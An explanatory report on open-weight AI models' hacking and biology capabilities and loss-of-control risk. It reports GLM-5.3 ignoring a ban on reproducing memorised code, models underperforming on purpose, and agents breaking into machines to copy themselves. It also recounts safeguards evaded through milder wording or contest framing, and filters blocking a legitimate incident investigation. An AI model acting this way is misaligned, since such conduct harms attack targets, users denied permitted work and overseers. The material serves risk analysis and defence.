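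Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had planned, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, every gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training of a base model that was already public, so another group with enough money and skill could have attempted the same. This is close to the sudden improvement of circulating models that Toner feared, and two or three weeks of caution over GLM-5.3 could not have prevented it.

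Z.ai defended the release by arguing that strong defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the partners of a few closed-model companies. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. A downloaded copy keeps the refusal training but doesn't include the screening and monitoring systems.

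### How capable GLM-5.3 is

GLM-5.3 is about as good as the best closed models at finding known flaws, but clearly behind most of them at exploiting flaws. The first three rows below are from Z.ai's own tests.

| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% |
| Z.ai: building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% |
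| Z.ai: exploits built within six hours (ExploitGym, 869 tasks) | 130 | 39 | 293 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute: ExploitBench | 52.1% | 21.0% | 32.6% (Opus 4.8) |
| Anthropic: share of attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | Not reported | 14% (Mythos) |

The Japanese result came close to being badly wrong. On its first attempt, the institute gave GLM-5.3 just 3.8%, less than GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model had never submitted an attack for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52.1%. In seven tasks, GLM-5.3 was then able to run any code it chose. All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in total. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a much longer lag and told defenders they had more time.

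CAISI's score for the same benchmark was higher, about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute mostly allowed one. The 61% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had given Mythos Preview in July, but the scoring may have changed between the two evaluations, since GLM-5.2's published score rose from 21.4% to 24%.

The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, and refused none. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

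Several of these results may overstate what GLM-5.3 can do to real targets. The Japanese institute tested attacks on one component of Chrome, without the full browser's protective barriers. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen analyses of them in training. Irregular found direct evidence of this kind of problem in a separate test, where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, reconstructing the original code from memory had helped the model. When Irregular forbade it to write out remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Memory is less useful against a private program the model has never seen, though much of the world's important software is open-source.

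*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

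Anthropic gains commercially if customers or governments distrust open models. Its view of GLM-5.3's ability is still credible, because CAISI and the Japanese institute, which don't sell models, also found a large advance. Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the attacks and included one of its own products. The exact percentage hardly matters for private copies.

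### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Early access helped defenders find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, and rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

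After a flaw is found, someone has to report it to the software's maintainers, who must confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the fix. A model can speed up some of this work, but many maintainers are volunteers with limited time, and a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever an update arrives.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% of the combined total was therefore marked as fixed roughly seven months after Glasswing began.

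If all 217 fixes date from those seven months, maintainers completed about 31 a month. At that rate, the other 4,866 would take 13 years. This estimate shows how far fixes lagged behind discoveries, but it isn't a forecast, because the rate will probably rise as maintainers get better tools and work through reports they have already received.

The ledger may also make the situation look worse than it is. It can be out of date, and Glasswing's members may have fixed flaws in their own products without recording the fixes there. Maintainers may have dealt with the most dangerous flaws first, and some of the others may be of little use to an attacker. On the other hand, a flaw marked as fixed is still present on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the update.

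A published fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench roughly measures the skill of turning such a fix into an attack. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which Epoch AI reported in October, used fixes that hadn't yet reached users. In April, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, had predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Defenders therefore need to install fixes sooner after publication, as well as write them faster.

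### Did defenders have enough time?

Glasswing's members had 150 days, about five months, between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Whether their head start ended then depends on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, counted back from the August announcement, puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from mid-April, when Mythos Preview was new. Barry's estimate of six or seven months would put it at the level of those from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

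On the reading most generous to defenders, the members' window lasted 211 days, or almost seven months, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. AISI had found that model comparable to the later Mythos 5, so it is hard to argue that open-weight models were still behind Mythos Preview by then.

Even seven months wasn't enough to fix most of the reported flaws. For the software in Anthropic's ledger, adaptation took longer than the lag, so the condition failed. It may have held for some products of the large companies in Glasswing, which had the model from the start and could fix their own code, but no public count can confirm this. Most small organisations never had Mythos Preview. Z.ai gave its chosen partners GLM-5.3 two or three weeks early, but everyone else got the weights on the same day as the attackers.

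Failing the condition won't necessarily lead to disaster, because attackers also need time to learn a new tool, choose targets and find ways to profit. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its public launch did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines this argument.

CAISI's figures support only part of the sceptics' comparison. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%) but worse at building exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). It was also a closed model, so OpenAI could tighten its safeguards. The quiet launch is a reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could run an equally capable model without safeguards.

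Z.ai's delay of two or three weeks was long enough to fix a few urgent flaws and warn the owners of important systems. It also showed that a Chinese developer of open-weight models would hold back weights for security reasons. But it added only a little time to the lag between closed and open models, and defenders had a backlog of thousands of flaws to fix. A delay also achieves little unless defenders have access to the model and the staff to act on what it finds.

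### The next window

If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, they will match the closed models of November 2026 between about March and June 2027. People could then download a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten simulated attacks in Irregular's assessment.

This is only an extrapolation. The range comes from a few models and one family of tests, and the lag has already shrunk since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, and could shrink again. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench within about two months, without a new base model. On general ability, Raschka put the best open-weight model three months behind closed models. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, the date would move up to February.

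The lag could also grow. Developers of closed models may make another advance that others find hard to copy, or get better at preventing distillation. Companies that release open models may weaken their models' hacking skills more successfully than Moonshot did, or decide not to release them at all. Governments may also intervene, and some proposals would require a minimum lag.

Defenders have more influence over the other two terms in the condition. Closed-model companies could reduce the access delay for small maintainers by giving them findings and proposed fixes without giving them the model. An article in Lawfare argues that it is hopeless to keep models like Mythos 5 from criminals, and that governments should concentrate on tightening security across public and private systems and prepare for everyone to have such a model running on a desktop computer. The claim of hopelessness is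 stronger than the evidence requires, since even a short lag helps defenders who are ready to use it, but the advice on security makes sense however long the lag is.

Better priorities could also shorten adaptation time for the flaws that matter most. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that organisations check which flaws an open-weight model has exploited in tests, whether they use the affected software, and whether outsiders can reach it. They would then combine the answers with existing severity ratings to decide what to fix first. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this method improves their decisions. It also warns them not to postpone a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, since an attacker may try different tools and settings.

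The uncertainty about 2027 is a reason to plan for the early date. If defenders prepare for March and a comparable open-weight model arrives in June, they will have spent some money early. If they prepare for June and it arrives in March, attackers will have it for three months before the defences are ready.

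## Attack and defence when everyone has the same model

Once an open-weight model matches the best closed ones, defenders lose their head start. Attackers and defenders can run the same model, and the harm depends on which side it helps more. In a July 2026 open letter supporting open-weight models, many technology companies asserted that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement Anthropic published that month, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the opposite was at least as likely and gave biology as an example. The companies and Amodei could each be right about different fields.

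### How the balance can shift

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. One way to measure it is to fix the ratio of the two sides' spending, for instance at one to one, and ask how well the attacker can expect to do. Many earlier scholars assumed that the scale of spending made no difference. On that assumption, if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million should just overcome $2 million.

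Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little because the attacker can go round it. Doubling the spending to wall the whole border makes the defence far more than twice as effective.

Their main example from computing is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to hold

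zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

where the fraction is the share of flaws that the defender missed. The second column below applies this to a program with 100 flaws. The third column adds a complication that Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out, which is that users install only half of the defender's fixes.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use if users install every fix | If users install half the fixes |
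|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If users install every fix, better searching for software flaws by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A better AI model has the same effect as extra effort, so a series of stronger and stronger open models could make software less safe for a while and then much safer. In this simple model, defenders start to gain only if users install more than half the fixes.

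The result also depends on the number of flaws staying fixed, but real programs gain new ones with every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Withers (2025) is less hopeful. In *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers calls the flaws in complex software "effectively inexhaustible" under present methods of writing it. Defenders may therefore reach the safe end of the table for small, stable programs long before they do for a web browser.

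The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. When each side finds 50 flaws, complete overlap leaves the attacker with none to exploit instead of 25. Attackers can reduce this advantage by fine-tuning their copy or giving it better tools, and they have no reason to publish what they learn.

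### The Hugging Face investigation

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The agents then collected login credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

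The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. To analyse it with AI, investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the filters on the closed models they tried first blocked the requests. Those models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

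Brookings argues from this case that the guardrails on closed models can create security problems. Guardrails can also fail to stop criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to have permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got past the objection with milder wording. A filter has trouble distinguishing an investigator from a criminal because both may send the same code.

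The Hugging Face case supports a narrower claim than the open letter's. GLM-5.2 helped the company understand a break-in but didn't prevent it. The model was also about four months behind the closed frontier in hacking, so the case shows the value of having a capable open model but doesn't show the value of releasing every stronger one. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

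Closed-model companies can also reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved security teams, less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure. This would help an organisation that had applied before the attack, though it would still have to send its logs to an outside company. Organisations without a security team probably wouldn't apply.

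### Organisations that can't keep up

A company such as Google can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) worry more about "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

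Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have escaped attack because skilled hackers are scarce and have better targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of bringing in $50,000, or $2,500 on average. A hacker whose time costs $10,000 will leave the firm alone. If a model does the work for $500, about the price of ten GLM-5.2 runs on AISI's simulated company network, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences are no worse.

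Even urgent fixes reach users slowly. The American government's cybersecurity agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in a study by the telecommunications company Verizon fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data predates the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so AI doesn't explain the decline. The 26% is far below half, though it measures something different from the share of fixes installed in the table above.

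Some devices no longer get fixes because their makers have stopped supporting them. A newly found flaw in such a device helps only attackers, unless the owner replaces the device or disconnects it from the internet. OpenAI lists these ageing systems among the weaknesses that criminals can exploit without the most advanced models. Its cybersecurity plan opposes both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations.

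Several researchers have modelled the race as a queue, in which flaws arrive and wait until someone fixes or exploits them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) found that if AI speeds up the arrival of flaws, attacks and fixes by the same factor of four, the typical number of open flaws stays the same. But a hospital with that many open flaws should still suffer about four times as many successful attacks a year, because everything happens four times as fast. When AI speeds up attackers more than defenders, the rate of successful attacks rises disproportionately.

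Speeding up only one part of the defence may not help much either. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) concludes that finding flaws faster isn't enough if an organisation can't test and install fixes at the same pace. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which AI speeds up patching, but defenders find flaws too slowly and the number of attacks grows without limit.

### Will AI favour defenders of software in the end?

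Withers judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, because automated tools could watch a whole network at little cost. But the most capable models do better the longer they run, which makes a thorough search of a system expensive. If each search costs $1,000, a company with 500 systems has to spend $500,000 to search them all, while an attacker can choose to search just one.

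Attackers can also put up with less reliable tools. If an AI-written attack fails, they can try another target, but a faulty fix can shut down the systems it was meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that critical industries find it hard to adopt AI defences because there are no standard ways to check their quality.

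Withers also worried about AI that could carry out a whole attack without human help, which seemed speculative at the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did this ten months later.

Greg Brockman is more optimistic about the long run in his August 2026 essay *The Defender's Window*. He is the president of OpenAI, which sells security tools based on its closed models. He predicts that the next open-weight release will probably speed up threats significantly. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies this release as GLM-5.3. But Brockman thinks AI may eventually make defence cheaper than attack. OpenAI is training models to write code with far fewer flaws, and models that are good at mathematics could prove that a program has certain security properties. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, both would reduce the number of flaws to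 find.

In a small demonstration, Brockman had ChatGPT examine a personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, though many were probably harmless on their own. The website was simple and its owner could change anything without asking permission, which is rarely the case with a hospital's computer systems.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox fit Brockman's short-term prediction, although they were tests and don't show how much real crime has increased. The long-term prediction is plausible for new software written with these tools, but an organisation still running a 2015 system in 2030 would benefit much less.

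Withers proposed the kind of phased release that Project Glasswing later tried. How well phased release works depends partly on whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones can. If they do, defenders with a closed model can find in advance any flaw that a weaker open model would later reveal. Otherwise, the open model may reveal flaws that the closed one missed.

### Why biological defence is slower

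A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer, because someone has to notice the outbreak, identify the virus, develop and test a vaccine or drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. An AI model that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only those few days. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines in December, and vaccinating half the world's population took about another year.

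Amodei argues that attackers would have an advantage because defence takes longer. Sufficiently capable models might let people quickly make weapons from pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei doesn't claim to have proved this, but presents it as a risk for developers to test for before release.

Biology also differs from software in a deeper way. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can remove it, so a long enough search eventually favours defence. A scientist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous hasn't removed anything, and may have helped an attacker. In biology, giving both sides a better model therefore doesn't lead to a point where the defender has fixed every weakness.

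### What novices achieved in the laboratory

The best reply to Amodei is that the attacker's work is slow and physical too. A model can explain a procedure, but someone still has to keep cells alive and notice when a sample is contaminated. If a model doesn't help much with the physical work, few people can exploit the asymmetry.

The research group Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The group gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out a series of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main measure was how many people completed all three core steps in producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making the virus itself.

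Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) managed this, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The estimate is imprecise because so few succeeded in either group. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. AI may have helped with individual steps. Among participants who stayed for the full eight weeks, 80% of those with AI successfully grew cells, compared with 63% of those without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall trend positive because people with AI did better at 16 of 17 parts of the work.

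Tests on paper and on computers give a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The tasks included virology questions and computer-based biology work, but no laboratory work. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the Active Site trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models with high scores like these evidently didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers.

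The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices an enormous advantage. It counts somewhat against Greenblatt's fear that o3 could already help amateurs substantially, although an effect smaller than a 2.6-fold increase could still matter. It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which may be better at interpreting photographs of a failed experiment or planning the next attempt. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, whom a model's advice might help more because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

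The effect on public safety is even harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold gain is outside the range consistent with the 2025 trial's results, so a repeat with current models could reveal a real change.

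### Defences that work against many diseases

The difficulty of laboratory work gives defenders time to build protections that don't depend on knowing which virus will come. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. But a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't screen, so screening depends on nearly all of them taking part.

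The law has left gaps here. An American framework from 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't cover purchases made with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The British government's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary.

Cleaner indoor air would work against any virus that spreads through the air, including a new one. In a well-mixed room, raising the supply of clean air from two room volumes an hour to eight would cut the concentration of viral particles to about a quarter. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and infections fell in the same proportion, that number would drop to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. The benefit would be smaller in real outbreaks, because viruses also spread at close range and in homes without good filters.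 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious particles in buildings in 2023, but building owners have to follow it only where a law or contract requires it.

Early detection gives every other defence more time to work. Laboratories can test sewage and samples from travellers for genetic traces of a new virus before doctors notice unusual illness. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found nine days sooner will have infected one-eighth as many people. Early detection helps only if health authorities act on the warning.

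Equipping most buildings with good air filters would take years, much like replacing old computers. But once the filters are installed, an attacker can't get round them simply by choosing a different airborne virus. Biological defence could therefore eventually catch up with attack, mainly through construction and regulation, and a more capable model would speed up only part of that work.

### One download, two fields

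In software, open models help defenders at organisations that can search their systems for flaws and install fixes quickly, and they may help many more organisations as new code improves. In biology, open models probably don't help defenders once a model can guide someone through the laboratory work, unless broad defences are already in place.

Hacking and biology therefore need different release rules. For hacking, a delay of some months can be useful if maintainers get early access and help with repairs, but withholding a model for years would deprive defenders of a valuable tool. For biology, a few months would barely be enough to start a vaccine trial, so a sensible rule would make release depend on how far screening and other protections had spread, however long that took.

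A developer can't easily apply both rules to one general-purpose model, because anyone who downloads it for security work also gets any information it contains about biological viruses. If filtering biology out of the training data works at the largest scale, the developer could release the model on the schedule that suits software. Otherwise, the developer has to hold the whole model back until the slower defences in biology are ready.

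## Open release and loss of control over AI

A capable AI system might cause harm that nobody intended, by pursuing an aim its developer never meant to give it and resisting people who try to stop it. Researchers call this loss of control. Misuse, such as a biological attack or a hacking campaign, needs a person who wants to do harm. Researchers treat loss of control separately because deterring criminals doesn't help against it. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, might help.

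Open release could lead to loss of control in two ways. A developer might publish a model without noticing that its aims are bad, or someone might download a well-behaved model, retrain it to pursue bad aims and set it loose. The second case begins as misuse but may end with a system that even the person who retrained it can't control.

### Why nobody can withdraw the model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic did this for legal reasons, but it could shut down a model that began to misbehave in the same way. Moonshot can't shut down the copies of Kimi K3 that other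 people have downloaded.

Tests before release may not reveal a model's bad aims. A reader of Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* described the worst case, in which a model deliberately does badly on its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and it spreads by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that models can underperform on purpose when told to. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for cases where models reasoned about underperforming unprompted. It found none, though a model could underperform without writing down its reasons.

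A model released with good aims may lose them if someone retrains it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that training a model to follow a written set of principles, as Anthropic does, offers little or no defence once anyone can retrain the weights. Even a developer that solved alignment would therefore protect only the copies that nobody modified.

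### How an AI system could spread by itself

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with introducing the idea of "rogue replication" in 2024. METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat.

Such a system could rent computers from a cloud company if it earned or stole enough money and got past the company's identity checks. It could instead break into other people's machines.

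Next, the model would have to put a working copy of itself on the new machine. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer's guarded computers, but an open-weight model can download them. In some of Air and colleagues' experiments, the AI agent noticed that the weights it had to copy were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there, although nobody had suggested it.

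Finally, enough copies would have to survive. The owner of one machine can switch it off, but that doesn't affect the copies elsewhere. Whether their number grows depends on

new copies per copy = copies made per day × days before removal

Suppose each copy makes another every four days. If defenders remove each copy after two days on average, it makes an average of half a copy first, and the population dies out. If they take ten days, it makes 2.5 copies and the population grows. Ten days is the median time companies need to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 security report that Air and colleagues cite. A copy on a home device that nobody monitors might run for months.

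### What tests have found

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) broke replication down into 86 small tasks. The models tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. The UK AI Security Institute reports that on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The institute still thought real-world success unlikely, because a system would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

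Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the later steps together in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave an agent running on the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts.

Air and colleagues required an AI agent to break into a machine before copying a model to it. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application, extract login details, copy the model's weights and software to the machine, and get the copy to answer requests. The closed models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own.

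| Model | Weights | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |

These figures leave out attempts where the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, but users could get around refusals by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

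In a further experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each break-in used a different flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The targets were easy, though. They had no intrusion detection, they stored login details where the agent could find them, and the researchers told the agent where each one was. Each target also needed a powerful AI chip, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have both such a chip and flaws the agent can exploit.

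In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied a way round this obstacle that uses cheap connected devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at past rates.

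Such a replicator would spread slowly, taking days to double in number. But at one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any.

These experiments test whether models can replicate, which is different from whether they are inclined to. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had never seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. But *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which Air and colleagues cite, reports that over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of computers. Inclination matters less with open weights, because one user who wants a model to spread can tell it to.

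Some companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that no longer delays releases, and that Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards.

### If researchers solved alignment

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that catastrophe could follow even if every AI system faithfully did what its owner wanted. Herd expects that the first AI systems with general human-level ability will follow orders, because obedience is probably easier to build than good values and because the people in charge like power.

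The first owner could try to stop everyone else from building such a system. That would take sabotage and then constant monitoring, at the risk of nuclear war, so Herd thinks the owner probably wouldn't do it. A growing number of people would then own systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system designs a better one. Eventually one owner would tell a system to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks the first to do so would probably win.

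Open release would make Herd's argument more pressing by adding owners, though the argument isn't specifically about open weights. Suppose each owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that order in a given year, independently of the others. With nine owners, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one gives it in a given year is 0.9%. With a thousand owners, it is 63%. Herd thinks humanity could survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

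Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also doubts that alignment is enough. Nielsen argues that the basic danger of AI far more capable than people is the power it would confer, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, even if the AI stays under human control.

A reader found a tension in Herd's argument. If the first attacker wins, the first owner could also have stopped everyone else without much trouble, but if stopping everyone else is hard, an attacker can't secure a lasting victory either. The reply was that an attack can be feasible but still dangerous and bloody, so responsible owners might keep putting it off until a worse owner acted.

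### Could well-behaved systems contain the others?

A more hopeful answer is that well-behaved systems would greatly outnumber hostile ones. They could fix software flaws, look for intruders and help their owners unite against an aggressor. One of Herd's readers suggested that deterrence would grow with the number of owners, since the others would naturally ally against whoever attacked first. Another doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology.

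How much computing power hostile AI systems would need to match the rest of the world's defences depends on how useful a chip is for attack compared with defence. If it is equally useful for both, they would need half the world's computing power. If it is ten times as useful for attack, they would need about 9%, and if it is a thousand times as useful, 0.1%. They could also gather computing power secretly by copying themselves before doing anything noticeable.

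More computing power wouldn't help much with some defences. A million well-behaved systems could design better air filters, but people would still have to install them. Having more well-behaved systems also helps less if they share a weakness. If most people ran copies of one open-weight model, a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the rest. To find hidden systems, a majority might also have to watch everybody. Herd lists universal surveillance by a coalition as a possible solution, though an unpleasant one if it destroyed privacy.

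The hopeful view that defenders could withstand rogue AI is fairly convincing for the models of late 2026, because rogue copies of GLM-5.2 on television boxes would face companies with stronger models and vastly more chips. It is least convincing for biology, where defence is slow and a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

### How open weights could reduce the danger

Open weights can also make loss of control less likely. Greenblatt points out that outside safety researchers can retrain an open model however they like, use a version without refusals, and examine its internal computations. Air and colleagues, for example, needed a model's weights to test whether it would copy them. Outside researchers can also publish results that a company might prefer to withhold.

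People disagree about how much safety research needs the largest models. One reader, who had looked twice for safety research using DeepSeek's R1 and V3, said that researchers had barely used them. Researchers instead used smaller models, such as the 32-billion-parameter QwQ and an 8-billion-parameter version of R1. Someone replied that people did use Llama 70B, that models of this size could come fairly close to the frontier, and that researchers would probably move to somewhat bigger ones. The first reader also expected large models to become more useful for safety research as the tools improved, and called the question quite uncertain.

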